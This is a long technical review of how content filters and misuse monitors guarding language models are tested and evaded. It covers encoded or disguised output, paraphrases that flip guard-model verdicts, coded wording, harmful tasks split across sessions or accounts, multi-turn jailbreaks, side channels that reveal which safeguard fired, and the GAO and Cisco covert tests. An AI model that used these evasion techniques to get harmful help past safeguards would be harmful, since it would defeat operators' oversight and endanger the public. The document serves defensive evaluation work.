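The rate fell by about half, but two attacks are too few to be confident of the improvement. At the older rate, about four would be expected, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five. A later system that also read whole exchanges had 5 attacks in about 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as the exchange classifier, which makes a real improvement more likely. The counts include every kind of attack, so they don't isolate the effect on disguised output. The exchange classifier also used about 50% more computing power than the older system.

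### Blocking output that cannot be read

A service can withhold any passage that its filter can't read. Anthropic already trains its input classifiers to block ciphers. To block them in answers too, an operator needs a way to recognise unreadable text.

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses the average number of characters per token to flag scrambled text. A tokeniser breaks such text into many short pieces, as it does with unfamiliar scripts. In one example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in plain English and 294 after a simple letter substitution, so the average falls from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1. With the tokeniser in this example, the method flags anything below 2.92.

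They tested this on about 20,000 English prompts and the same prompts in five standard encodings. Accuracy was above 99% for every encoding with all four tokenisers. For one tokeniser, accuracy was 99.6% on four of the five encodings. These figures probably match because most of the errors are the same plain prompts, wrongly flagged each time, which would put the false-positive rate at around 0.8%. The method can also find encoded passages inside ordinary text by checking a few tokens at a time.

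That rate applies to ordinary English prompts. Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so Zychlinski and Kainan added a second tokeniser to identify other scripts, and they did not test disguised text in those scripts. They also did not test the kinds of harmless output that look most like encoded text:

- images embedded in web pages as text
- hashes, the short fingerprints that software uses to check files
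- encryption keys and certificates
- compressed program code
- long identifiers in logs and databases
- DNA and protein sequences

Coding assistants often produce encoded or reformatted text. If 5% of an assistant's harmless answers contained such text and the filter blocked them all, the false-positive rate would be at least 5%, or 50 times the 0.1% that Anthropic used to set its probe's threshold. A homework helper could block the same text and few users would notice.

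Operators can reduce the damage by decoding what they can and blocking only what remains. Hashes are still a problem because they can't be reversed, so a decoder can't confirm that a hash is harmless, and it can look just like encoded text of the same length. Allowing short strings and blocking long ones is a reasonable compromise, because a short string can't hold much information. The service should count all the unreadable text in a conversation together, or a long message could get through in pieces. The test set also needs plenty of harmless encoded text, with a separate false-positive rate measured on it.

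### What theory rules out

Two papers give proofs that no filter outside the model can be perfect. The proofs are sound, but they rest on assumptions that matter a great deal when judging a real filter.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with harmful programs. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem applies to malware because some programs act as malware and others don't.

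Suppose someone seals off a program so that it can do no harm, then adds a harmful routine that starts when the program finishes. The combined program does harm only if the original finishes. A perfect malware filter could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936, so no malware filter can be perfect.

The theorem assumes unlimited memory and a filter that must be right about every program. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, although checking what programs do is still hard in practice. A filter can also block any program it can't analyse, or accept a small error rate. The theorem doesn't set a minimum for that rate.

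**Reversible changes.** Glukhov and colleagues' other argument works for texts of limited length. It makes three assumptions:

1. The model can apply any reversible change to its answer that the user describes.
2. The user may know how to reverse the change, and the filter doesn't know what the change was.
3. If a text is forbidden, a changed version is forbidden too whenever the recipient can reverse it.

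Suppose the policy permits text A and forbids text B. Some reversible change turns B into A, so when the filter sees A, the model may have started from B. The user may be able to recover B, so by the third assumption A must also be forbidden. The same argument applies to every permitted text, so if the policy forbids anything, a filter that follows it strictly must block everything.

This shows that a filter with access only to the answer can never determine with certainty whether it hides harmful content, but it can still estimate how likely that is. A weather report could encode a page of weapons instructions, but only if the report is long enough to carry the details or the decoding rule contains them. If the rule contains them, the user already had the instructions. Glukhov and colleagues note that real attackers would need a general rule that doesn't depend on knowing the answer in advance.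 Simple rules of this kind tend to produce scrambled-looking text, which a filter can block. Natural-sounding text that carries a hidden message remains a problem.

The paper also says that the strict result does not cover exchange classifiers, which read the request together with the answer. It does not consider activation probes, which use the model's internal activations. Both are therefore outside the proof, though that does not mean they are reliable.

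The result also depends on the filter having to judge meaning. Sometimes an operator only needs to stop a few known strings, such as passwords. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple output check for known secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check finds a secret only in the forms it looks for, so anyone relying on such a result should ask whether the test counted encoded copies as leaks.

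**Filters with less computing power.** Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. One kind asks the solver to start with a number, square it t times, and keep only the remainder after dividing by n, where n is the product of two secret primes:

answer = r^(2ᵗ) mod n

For example, let r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can use a shortcut. The exponent 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6 × 10, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and a large t, the maker still needs only a moment, while the solver has to do every squaring in order.

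Ball and colleagues prove that someone can hide a harmful request behind a time-lock puzzle in a prompt that looks innocent. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but a filter that does much less computation does not, and it cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that harmless prompts vary enough to hide something in. It also uses a model specially built to find and solve the puzzles, which the researchers admit is contrived. Two further theorems cover filters with more computing power, but in those the model uses a cryptographic key to cooperate with the attacker.

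This theorem is about filters that read prompts. It rules out a guarantee that a prompt filter that uses little compute will work for every possible model, but it does not estimate how often such a filter fails with an ordinary model. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) extends the argument to prompt filters in commercial use.

Ball and colleagues' theorem for output filters holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. They prove that for any harmless model, there could be another model whose answers are harmful but look the same to every efficient filter. The proof uses a puzzle, this time one too hard for any practical computer to solve. An "oracle", a rule that can in effect solve the puzzle, defines which answers are harmful. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the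 theorem and notes the assumption that neither the model nor the filter can use this oracle.

The theorem therefore has little bearing on a user who decodes a disguised answer at home, since that user could not solve the puzzle either. It fits harm that appears only when someone acts on the answer, as in Ball and colleagues' example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They also note that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Weapons instructions that an expert would recognise in plain text are closer to that case.

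Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot make a model safe. Their theorems show that no vendor can guarantee a filter for every possible model and every kind of harm, but the miss rate for a particular model and kind of harm still has to be measured.

### Whether disguise makes answers worse

A model may make more mistakes when it has to disguise its answer. Anthropic tested this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but it got 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output.

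The questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. The model normally scored about 49 points above that. Under one attack it scored only about 7 points above it, little better than guessing, and under the other about 24. Both attacks also split up the request, so the output disguise may not account for the whole loss.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 28 jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%.

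Operators shouldn't assume that an encoded or reformatted answer will be too poor to use. They should measure how well the model answers in that form, and measure again whenever the service changes models. A good test has the model answer hard but harmless questions in the form, then compares the quality of the decoded answers with that of its normal ones. Having the model copy passages into the form is not enough, because a model may copy accurately and still reason badly while writing that way.

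## Testing paraphrase, coded wording and split requests

A harmful answer can also get past a filter in plain, readable language. The model may reword a passage that the filter would have recognised, or use innocent terms that the user has given a second meaning. An answer may also be dual-use, helping a locksmith and a burglar equally. Or a user may collect harmless answers that become dangerous only when combined. A filter that is better at recognising meaning will catch more reworded text. Coded terms, dual-use information and split requests are harder to catch because the answer alone may not show the harm. The filter then needs the request, some idea of the user's purpose, or the user's other conversations.

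### Filters that look for exact copies

Verbatim filters show the problem with rewording most clearly, because they can block every exact copy and still let copied material through. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built such a filter in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). Before the model writes each token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence on a stored list of training text. If so, it sets the token's probability to zero and the model chooses another. They stored the list in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally reports a false match.

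The researchers tested the method on GPT-Neo models, whose training data is public. They gave each model 50 tokens of a training passage and had it write the next 50. The filter made the results less similar to the originals, but some would still look copied to a human reader. The models had misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or written "&" for "and", then continued the passage. They did this without being asked to avoid the filter, because a near-copy was often the most likely text left once the exact next token was removed.

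Ippolito and colleagues also estimated how much a filter for exact copies would miss. They counted a passage as a near-copy if its BLEU score, a measure of overlapping phrases that runs from 0 to 1, was above 0.75. In the worst case, they found twice as many memorised passages this way as by searching for exact copies, so an exact filter would have missed half. They warn that the 0.75 cut-off probably includes some passages that aren't near-copies and leaves out some that are. A filter that matched shorter sequences would catch more near-copies but also block common phrases.

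GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had the same weakness. Its optional filter for blocking suggestions that match public code let through copied code with different variable names, capitalization or spacing, sometimes in response to ordinary prompts.

Copilot's filter still relies on matching. GitHub compares each suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters, with an index of public repositories. It refreshes the index only every few months, so the filter may miss even an exact copy of recent code. The "Block" setting also doesn't work everywhere. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent that writes code in the background keeps any code that matches and highlights it in a log. A company that has chosen "Block" should therefore test each Copilot product separately.

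Later research has not closed the gap. Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025), in *SCOPE*, note that defences based on surface matching may miss paraphrased text. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) presents a way to remove direct quotations, but describes this as necessary, not sufficient. Even near-verbatim copying remains possible. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got four commercial services to output text from copyrighted books despite their safeguards, though the amounts varied widely.

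### How often rewording changes a verdict

Rewording should affect a guard model less, since its developers train it to classify text by meaning. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guard models from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. They had a small language model reword each answer several times and discard any version whose meaning had changed. They counted the answers for which at least one rewording changed the guard model's verdict.

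Depending on the guard model, 36% to 75% of the answers it had confidently rated unsafe had at least one rewording that it rated safe. Fewer than 1% of the answers confidently rated safe had a rewording rated unsafe. Refusals could also get inconsistent scores. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, below the 0.5 needed to pass.

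The 36% to 75% range is the share of answers whose verdict changed under at least one rewording, not the chance that a single rewording gets through. If each rewording independently has a 5% chance of changing the verdict, 23% of answers will have at least one change after five rewordings and 64% after twenty. Some groups also seem to be very small, since several rates are round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%. The study measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a changed verdict may be a correction of a wrong one.

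Rewording can also remove the harm. Llama Guard 3 gave "Don't let anyone in" a score of 0.21 and the reworded "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.90. The reworded version is ordinary security advice, so the safe verdict is reasonable.

The language model that checked meanings could not be relied on to catch such cases. Pinneri and Louizos tested it on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs it accepted as equivalent, people had rated only 64% as very similar. Accepting only its most confident judgments raised that share to 92%, but it then found fewer than 7% of the very similar pairs. It probably does better on deliberate rewordings, most of which keep the meaning, but people still need to check harmful content.

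A filter can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. When Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models to give every version of an answer the average score of all its versions, verdicts changed less often between versions, but the models drifted towards rating everything safe and their accuracy on a separate benchmark fell. Pinneri and Louizos got better results by setting a more cautious target when a few versions scored much safer than the rest.

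### Running a rewording test

1. Choose harmful answers and closely related harmless ones, including some that the filter already gets wrong.
2. Have people or a language model write the same number of rewordings of each answer, varying the tone, length and sentence order.
3. Ask people who know the subject to check each rewording without seeing the filter's verdict. For harmful answers, they should confirm that the details that caused the harm are still present and correct. Discard the versions that fail and record how many there were.
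4. Run the filter on the originals and the rewordings at the threshold it uses in service. Run the originals twice to find out how often verdicts change by chance.
5. Report the changes in both directions, and the miss rate and false-positive rate before and after rewording.

Suppose a filter blocks 240 of 300 harmful answers, a miss rate of 20%, and each answer has one valid rewording. The filter lets through the rewordings of 36 blocked answers and blocks the rewordings of 15 that it had missed. The verdict changes for 51 answers, or 17%, but the miss rate rises only from 20% to 27%. A tester who started with only the blocked answers would see 36 of 240 get through, and might wrongly report a 15-point rise. Some of those 36 scored just above the threshold, so almost any change to the text could have pushed them below it.

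When each answer has several rewordings, the tester should report two rates. The share of all rewordings that get through estimates how often a chance change in wording gets an answer past the filter. The share of answers with at least one rewording that gets through is closer to how often a user could succeed by asking for version after version. The tester should calculate the uncertainty interval by resampling whole answers, keeping all of each answer's rewordings together.

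### When the request gives the words their meaning

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes red-teamers who had a model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". Such an answer looks harmless on its own. Analyzing the output more closely doesn't solve this, because the same answer could follow a request that defines the code or a real question about cooking. A classifier that sees only the output has to give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

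Adding a separate input classifier doesn't necessarily help. It reads the request before there is an answer, so neither classifier sees the two together.

The exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* first assesses the request, then judges each new batch of tokens in the context of the conversation. The service stores its calculations for the earlier text and reuses them, which keeps the amount of computation manageable. Anthropic used its existing input classifier as the exchange classifier, without special training.

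A tester can check an exchange classifier by putting the same coded answer after two requests, one that defines the code and one that uses the words in their ordinary sense. The filter should block only the answer to the coded request. The test should also include a coded request that the model refuses, because a filter that reads both sides may base its decision on the request alone, as HaloGuard's first version did. Some tests should define the code many messages before the answer. If the service passes only recent messages to the filter, the filter will lack the definition, just as an output-only filter would.

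### What Anthropic's comparison establishes

Anthropic's exchange classifier let through 2 high-risk attacks in about 226,000 queries, a lower rate than the older system of separate input and output classifiers, which let through 13 in about 695,000. The exchange classifier also refused less production traffic, 0.038% compared with 0.073%.

The paper gives no uncertainty intervals for these counts. The ones below are a separate calculation that treats the attacks as rare, independent events, so that the number found follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is μ, the probability of finding exactly k is

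P(k) = e^(−μ) · μᵏ / k!

The lower end of the 95% interval is the value of μ that gives a 2.5% chance of finding at least as many attacks as were observed. The upper end is the value that gives a 2.5% chance of finding that many or fewer. For 13 attacks, the interval for μ is 6.9 to 22.2, and for 2 attacks it is 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing the ends of each interval by the number of queries converts them to rates.

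| System | Attacks found | Attacks per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |

The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.5 to 19, so the older system might let through anywhere from half as many to 19 times as many attacks per query as the exchange classifier. If the measured rates are accurate, a test would need roughly two million queries per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference.

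Adding the later cascade, which also reads whole exchanges, brings the total for the newer systems to 7 attacks in about 795,000 queries. The interval for the ratio is then about 0.8 to 6, which is still consistent with no improvement. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because a red-teamer who finds a promising approach will send many related queries. Anthropic had also changed the questions and rewards by the time it tested the cascade.

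The original comparison also changed the guarded model and the classifier's size, along with how much of the conversation the filter saw. The separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Anthropic expects this difference to matter little because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. But a small internal model read the answers in the older system, while the exchange classifier used the larger Claude Haiku 3.5, which is why it needs roughly 50% more compute. Some of any improvement could come from the larger model. The counts therefore don't establish how much context helps, though the argument that coded answers require context is sound without them.

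### Content whose harm depends on purpose

Even a complete exchange may not reveal what a user intends. A company's security tester and an intruder can ask for the same network-scanning program and receive the same answer. A filter cannot classify both exchanges correctly from the text alone, so the policy has to define what counts as a miss.

Anthropic's rules for its classifiers allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Labellers can apply rules like these to an answer without guessing the user's motives. If a policy depends on the user's purpose, it should specify what evidence of that purpose is enough, such as a verified employer.

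A stated purpose in a request is weak evidence because anyone can type one. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) therefore recommends tracking what a model has produced separately from what users say they want. A tester can measure how much a filter relies on the stated purpose by changing only that and keeping the answer fixed. If the policy depends only on content, the filter's verdict should stay the same.

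*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of detecting dual-use help in AI agents' computer security work. An activation probe caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces of the transcripts, while a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts. The probe had trained on more than a million labelled pieces, which may explain some of its lead. That threshold would mean interrupting up to one legitimate job in twenty, and these results do not show how either monitor would perform at a stricter one.

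### Harm split over several answers

When a user splits a task within one conversation, an exchange classifier has access to all the pieces but may flag them too early or too late. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, a user divides a harmful task into 3 to 13 steps that each look innocent. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data at message 68, so a flag at message 1 would stop harmless work and one at message 71 would come after the damage.

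The researchers' own monitors separated harmful split tasks from harmless ones well, with an AUC of 0.95. But AUC doesn't measure when a monitor raises a flag, and all 17 monitor configurations did poorly at raising it within the right period.

If the user starts a new conversation for each step, an exchange classifier never receives the pieces together. Lowering its threshold won't reliably help, because each conversation may be harmless by itself. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets, splitting the operation into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic identified the misuse by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

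**Remembering a user's history** helps if the model reading it is capable enough. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), Llama Guard 3 judged the pieces of split requests one at a time with an AUC of 0.60, little better than guessing. A second method saved up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model judge them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a version of Llama Guard trained on such requests. False positives still rose considerably when harmful users mixed in many harmless requests. The study covers only requests, not answers.

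Isak and Dressman's system, Magnet, tracks answers across a user's sessions. Experts first list the components that a particular kind of attack requires. A language model then checks the output of each session for those components. Magnet adds any that appear to the user's record, never removes them, and flags the user once the record contains enough components of one attack. Harmless sessions add nothing to the record and do not offset what is already there.

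The researchers compared Magnet with a detector that judges each session separately and one that judges a user's 20 most suspicious messages together. The counts below are calculated from the paper's precision and recall, assuming that half of its 336 test cases were attacks.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 of 168 (44.6%) | 3 of 168 |
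| 20 most suspicious messages | 121 of 168 (72.0%) | 7 of 168 |
| Magnet | 126 of 168 (75.0%) | 6 of 168 |

Most of the gain comes simply from looking across sessions. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the detector that reads 20 messages, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

False positives are a serious problem when attackers are rare. If 100 of 100,000 users were attackers, Magnet would, at the rates found in testing, catch 75 of them and flag about 3,570 innocent users. The harmless test cases included failed attacks, so the false-positive rate for ordinary users may be lower. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that Magnet finds only the kinds of attack that experts have listed, and that a user could avoid it by spreading the work over several accounts. Coded wording could presumably get past it too, because Magnet reads only the model's output.

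Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' monitor is designed to look across accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the relevant conversations together. Only about 1% of requests are noticeably delayed.

The researchers hid cyberattacks split into several requests in ordinary traffic. With 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. With only ten times as many harmless conversations, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87% of attacks, at false-positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%. The standard one caught 75% at 2.7%. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests,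 so the model may already have answered others.

With false-positive rates this high, an operator might send flags to human reviewers instead of blocking users automatically. Tests of such a monitor should also include reworded attacks, because Brown and colleagues found that using different vocabulary for related tasks could split one attack across several groups and delay the review.

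## How users probe a filter and what their attempts reveal

Most people who try to get past a filter never see its scores or written policy. They send a request, look at what comes back and adjust the next one. The operator can learn from these attempts too, because a series of blocked requests from one account often reveals more about the user's purpose than any single message.

### Who tries, and why

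Many users who probe a filter are just trying to get their work done. A nurse whose question about overdoses is blocked will probably reword it and try again, which can look like the start of an attack. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

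Other users probe a filter out of curiosity. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". People on social media tried other names and found several more with the same effect, including those of an Australian mayor and an American law professor about whom ChatGPT had earlier made false claims. The names caused no trouble for developers using OpenAI's models through its API, so the block was evidently part of the ChatGPT product, outside the model. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake.

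Some users object to the policy itself. Users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, petitioned the company to remove its filter on sexual content and swapped workarounds in online forums. They also complained that the filter interrupted harmless scenes. The app lets users swipe for another version of a reply, so trying again takes almost no effort.

Workarounds can spread far beyond the people who invent them. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *"Do Anything Now"*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted online over a year and traced them to 131 communities. Twenty-eight accounts had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from people who received free access in return for sharing their logs. Some well-known jailbreak prompts appear in it repeatedly,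 from many different users. These users may not be typical, though, and the logs don't record what OpenAI's own filters decided.

Developers also pay people to look for weaknesses, and governments, journalists and campaigners run their own tests. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* describes a test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, published in March 2026, in which eight of ten popular chatbots helped testers posing as 13-year-olds plan violent attacks.

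A few users do intend harm. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentions users in Yemen who tried and failed to use an Anthropic model to build missiles. An attacker and a paid tester may send identical messages, so an operator needs to know which accounts belong to authorised testers before drawing conclusions from its logs.

### What a block gives away

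The way an answer fails to arrive can indicate which safeguard stopped it, though most of these signs also have innocent explanations.

| What the user notices | Likely cause | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| A stock message almost at once | An input filter blocked the request | A fault or a usage limit |
| A stock message after the usual wait | An output filter blocked the finished answer | A slow input filter |
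| An answer that stops partway | A streaming filter | A length limit or a lost connection |
| Text that appears and then vanishes | A filter that checks text after display | A fault in the app |
| A notice that another model has answered | A classifier declined to let the first model answer | A usage limit on the first model |
| A longer wait for sensitive questions | A cascade passed the text to a second filter | A busy server or a model that reasons for longer |
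| A refusal that discusses the question | A trained refusal | A second model rewrote the answer |

In January 2025, users who asked DeepSeek's chatbot app about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre saw an answer begin to appear and then disappear, and the app suggested talking about something else. They learned that the model would write the answer and that something outside the model had removed it. DeepSeek had published the model's weights, so people could also run it without the app. Answers then stopped disappearing, but the model often still refused or repeated the Chinese government's position, which suggests that those responses came from its training.

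When a filter stops an answer partway through, it also shows users roughly where the trigger is. ChatGPT's visible text ended just before a blocked name, so users could identify the cause without knowing anything about the software. A streaming filter that classifies text by meaning gives a less precise clue, because it may stop the answer several tokens after the trigger.

Delay is a weaker signal because a single slow answer could have many causes, but a user who sends similar requests many times can average out the ordinary variation. If a cascade's second filter adds half a second, the average may reveal that the first filter flagged the requests, even when the service answers them.

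Error messages can reveal much more than whether the filter blocked the text. Azure's main filter assigns one of four severity levels in each of four categories, so a result has 4⁴ = 256 possible values and can carry up to 8 bits of information, while "blocked" or "not blocked" carries at most one. Developers need these details to adjust their settings. But if their app shows the severity levels to users, someone rewording a request can see whether each change lowered the severity, even while every version is still blocked.

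However, users can still see whether a filter blocked them, even when its details are hidden. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that automated search using only this information has defeated strong deployed classifiers.

### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, secretly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bomb attack and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that all four produced information that could help someone carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours. GAO withheld its prompts and did not reveal which product gave which result.

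*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the method in more detail. The investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI, and would have ended a test after 24 working hours without a result. They began with prompts from published research, which failed on all four products, and then improvised based on each answer. A standard set of known jailbreak prompts would therefore have given all four products a perfect score.

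GAO also checked whether the plans were realistic by consulting a bomb squad commander and an expert from the electricity industry, and by sending investigators to some of the suggested locations. They found mistakes, including roads in the wrong place and high walls that would have hidden the targets (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). GAO still judged the information sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. It acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but said the products had assembled within hours what might otherwise take weeks or months.

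The companies assessed the same conversations differently. OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and concluded that three fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. That is 0.9%, but a person planning an attack may need only a few useful answers. GAO's Kevin Walsh told FedScoop (*Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, 2026) that one company, which he did not name, had sorted the responses to more than 300 prompts into roughly equal thirds: harmless answers, refusals, and answers that steered the user towards something less harmful. By either count the safeguards usually worked, but GAO still obtained what it was looking for.

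The tests show that a persistent person could get dangerous help from each product, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often, because GAO tested each product only once. Four successes in four tests give a 95% interval of about 40% to 100% for the success rate, and that treats four different products as one. The products have also changed. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and Anthropic said it could not verify the findings.

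Account type may also matter. The investigators started with free accounts and later paid for three of the services to get higher usage limits. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that it has separate moderation policies for paying US customers. A tester who uses only one kind of account could therefore miss a gap that affects another kind.

GAO could not tell which safeguard had failed, because a dangerous answer doesn't show whether a filter was checking for that kind of harm or whether one flagged the answer too late. GAO's results table also combines denied requests, removed information and suspended accounts in a single row, which is ticked for all four products. Two companies deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and GAO couldn't determine whether safeguards or errors were responsible.

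Nobody can calculate the filter's miss rate without knowing what caused each refusal. Suppose a tester gets 3 harmful answers and 100 refusals. If the model wrote all the refusals, the output filter received only 3 harmful answers and missed them all, a miss rate of 100%. If the filter produced all 100 refusals by blocking harmful answers, it missed 3 out of 103, or about 3%.

Testers need the developer's help to separate the two. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, and access to its internal monitoring models. Testers can use these to generate harmful answers and send them straight to the filter. The advantage of a covert test is that the company cannot treat the testers' accounts specially.

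### Cisco's five-turn test

Constantin, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Cisco researchers tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on biological weapons and got past the safeguards of all three within five turns. They gradually steered each conversation towards the subject. 金融界's *三款主流AI，五轮诱导，可泄露生物武器危险信息* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Chinese financial site, adds that the testers never made a sensitive request directly.

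This design tests whether the safeguards take earlier messages into account. An exchange classifier can process all five turns, so if the service sent it the whole conversation, missing context would not explain the failure.

The headline of Constantin's article gives an attack success rate of up to 88%. That could be the share of questions, conversations or individual messages that led to a harmful answer, and these rates can differ greatly. Suppose a tester asks 10 questions, sends five messages for each, and gets one harmful answer to 8 of the questions. The success rate is 80% per question but only 16% per message, because 8 of the 50 messages succeeded. A reader also needs to know which model was tested to get the 88%, and whether the judge required usable instructions or counted any information on the subject.

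Like GAO, Cisco tested the safeguards together, so its result doesn't show whether the filter or the model failed. Cisco also sells security products, including ones for AI systems, and benefits if customers believe the built-in safeguards aren't enough, so its result should be repeated independently. GAO's tests provide some support, since they also succeeded by continuing the conversation after a refusal. According to the Chinese summary, OpenAI had already found in 2024 tests that longer questioning could get past ChatGPT's restrictions.

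### What repeated attempts add up to

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

| Attempts | If each has a 1% chance | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

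If a filter cuts an attacker's chance of success per attempt to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. This helps a lot against someone who gives up after five tries, but much less against a program that can run all night.

Real attempts are not independent, so estimates that assume they are can be too high or too low. A filter with a fixed threshold normally gives the same verdict each time it sees the same text, so only a new answer from the model can change the outcome. Some requests are also much easier to get past a filter than others. Suppose that 10% of requests have a 10% chance of success on each attempt and the rest have none. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts at each request, only about 10% of the requests will have succeeded. In the extreme case, 1% of requests always succeed and the others never do, so trying again achieves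 nothing.

By contrast, a user who learns from each block needs fewer attempts. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each attempt, the chance of at least one success reaches 63% after 36 attempts. GAO's investigators worked this way when they adapted their questions to the answers.

Attempts also add up across people who share what they find. If 1,000 forum members each try ten times with a 0.01% chance per attempt, each has about a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is again 63%, and that person can then post the method for everyone else.

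A tester should measure success after, for example, 1, 10 and 100 attempts, rather than calculate the later figures from the first. The tester should also report whether they repeated the same request, reworded it at random or changed it in response to each block.

### Watching accounts as well as answers

A user who gets past a filter on the hundredth attempt has already given the operator 99 chances to notice. Davies and colleagues ran their search on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. They think repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on a standard account, and they recommend monitoring batches of requests as well as individual ones.

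Rate limits slow down large searches. The search against Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries, which would take almost two years on an account limited to 1,000 a day. With 100 accounts it would take about a week, so the operator also has to recognise accounts that work together, perhaps by their payment details or by the similarity of their requests. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would not affect someone working by hand. For example, if all 325 of the responses that OpenAI reviewed came from GAO's test, which lasted under 12 hours, the investigators received about one every two minutes.

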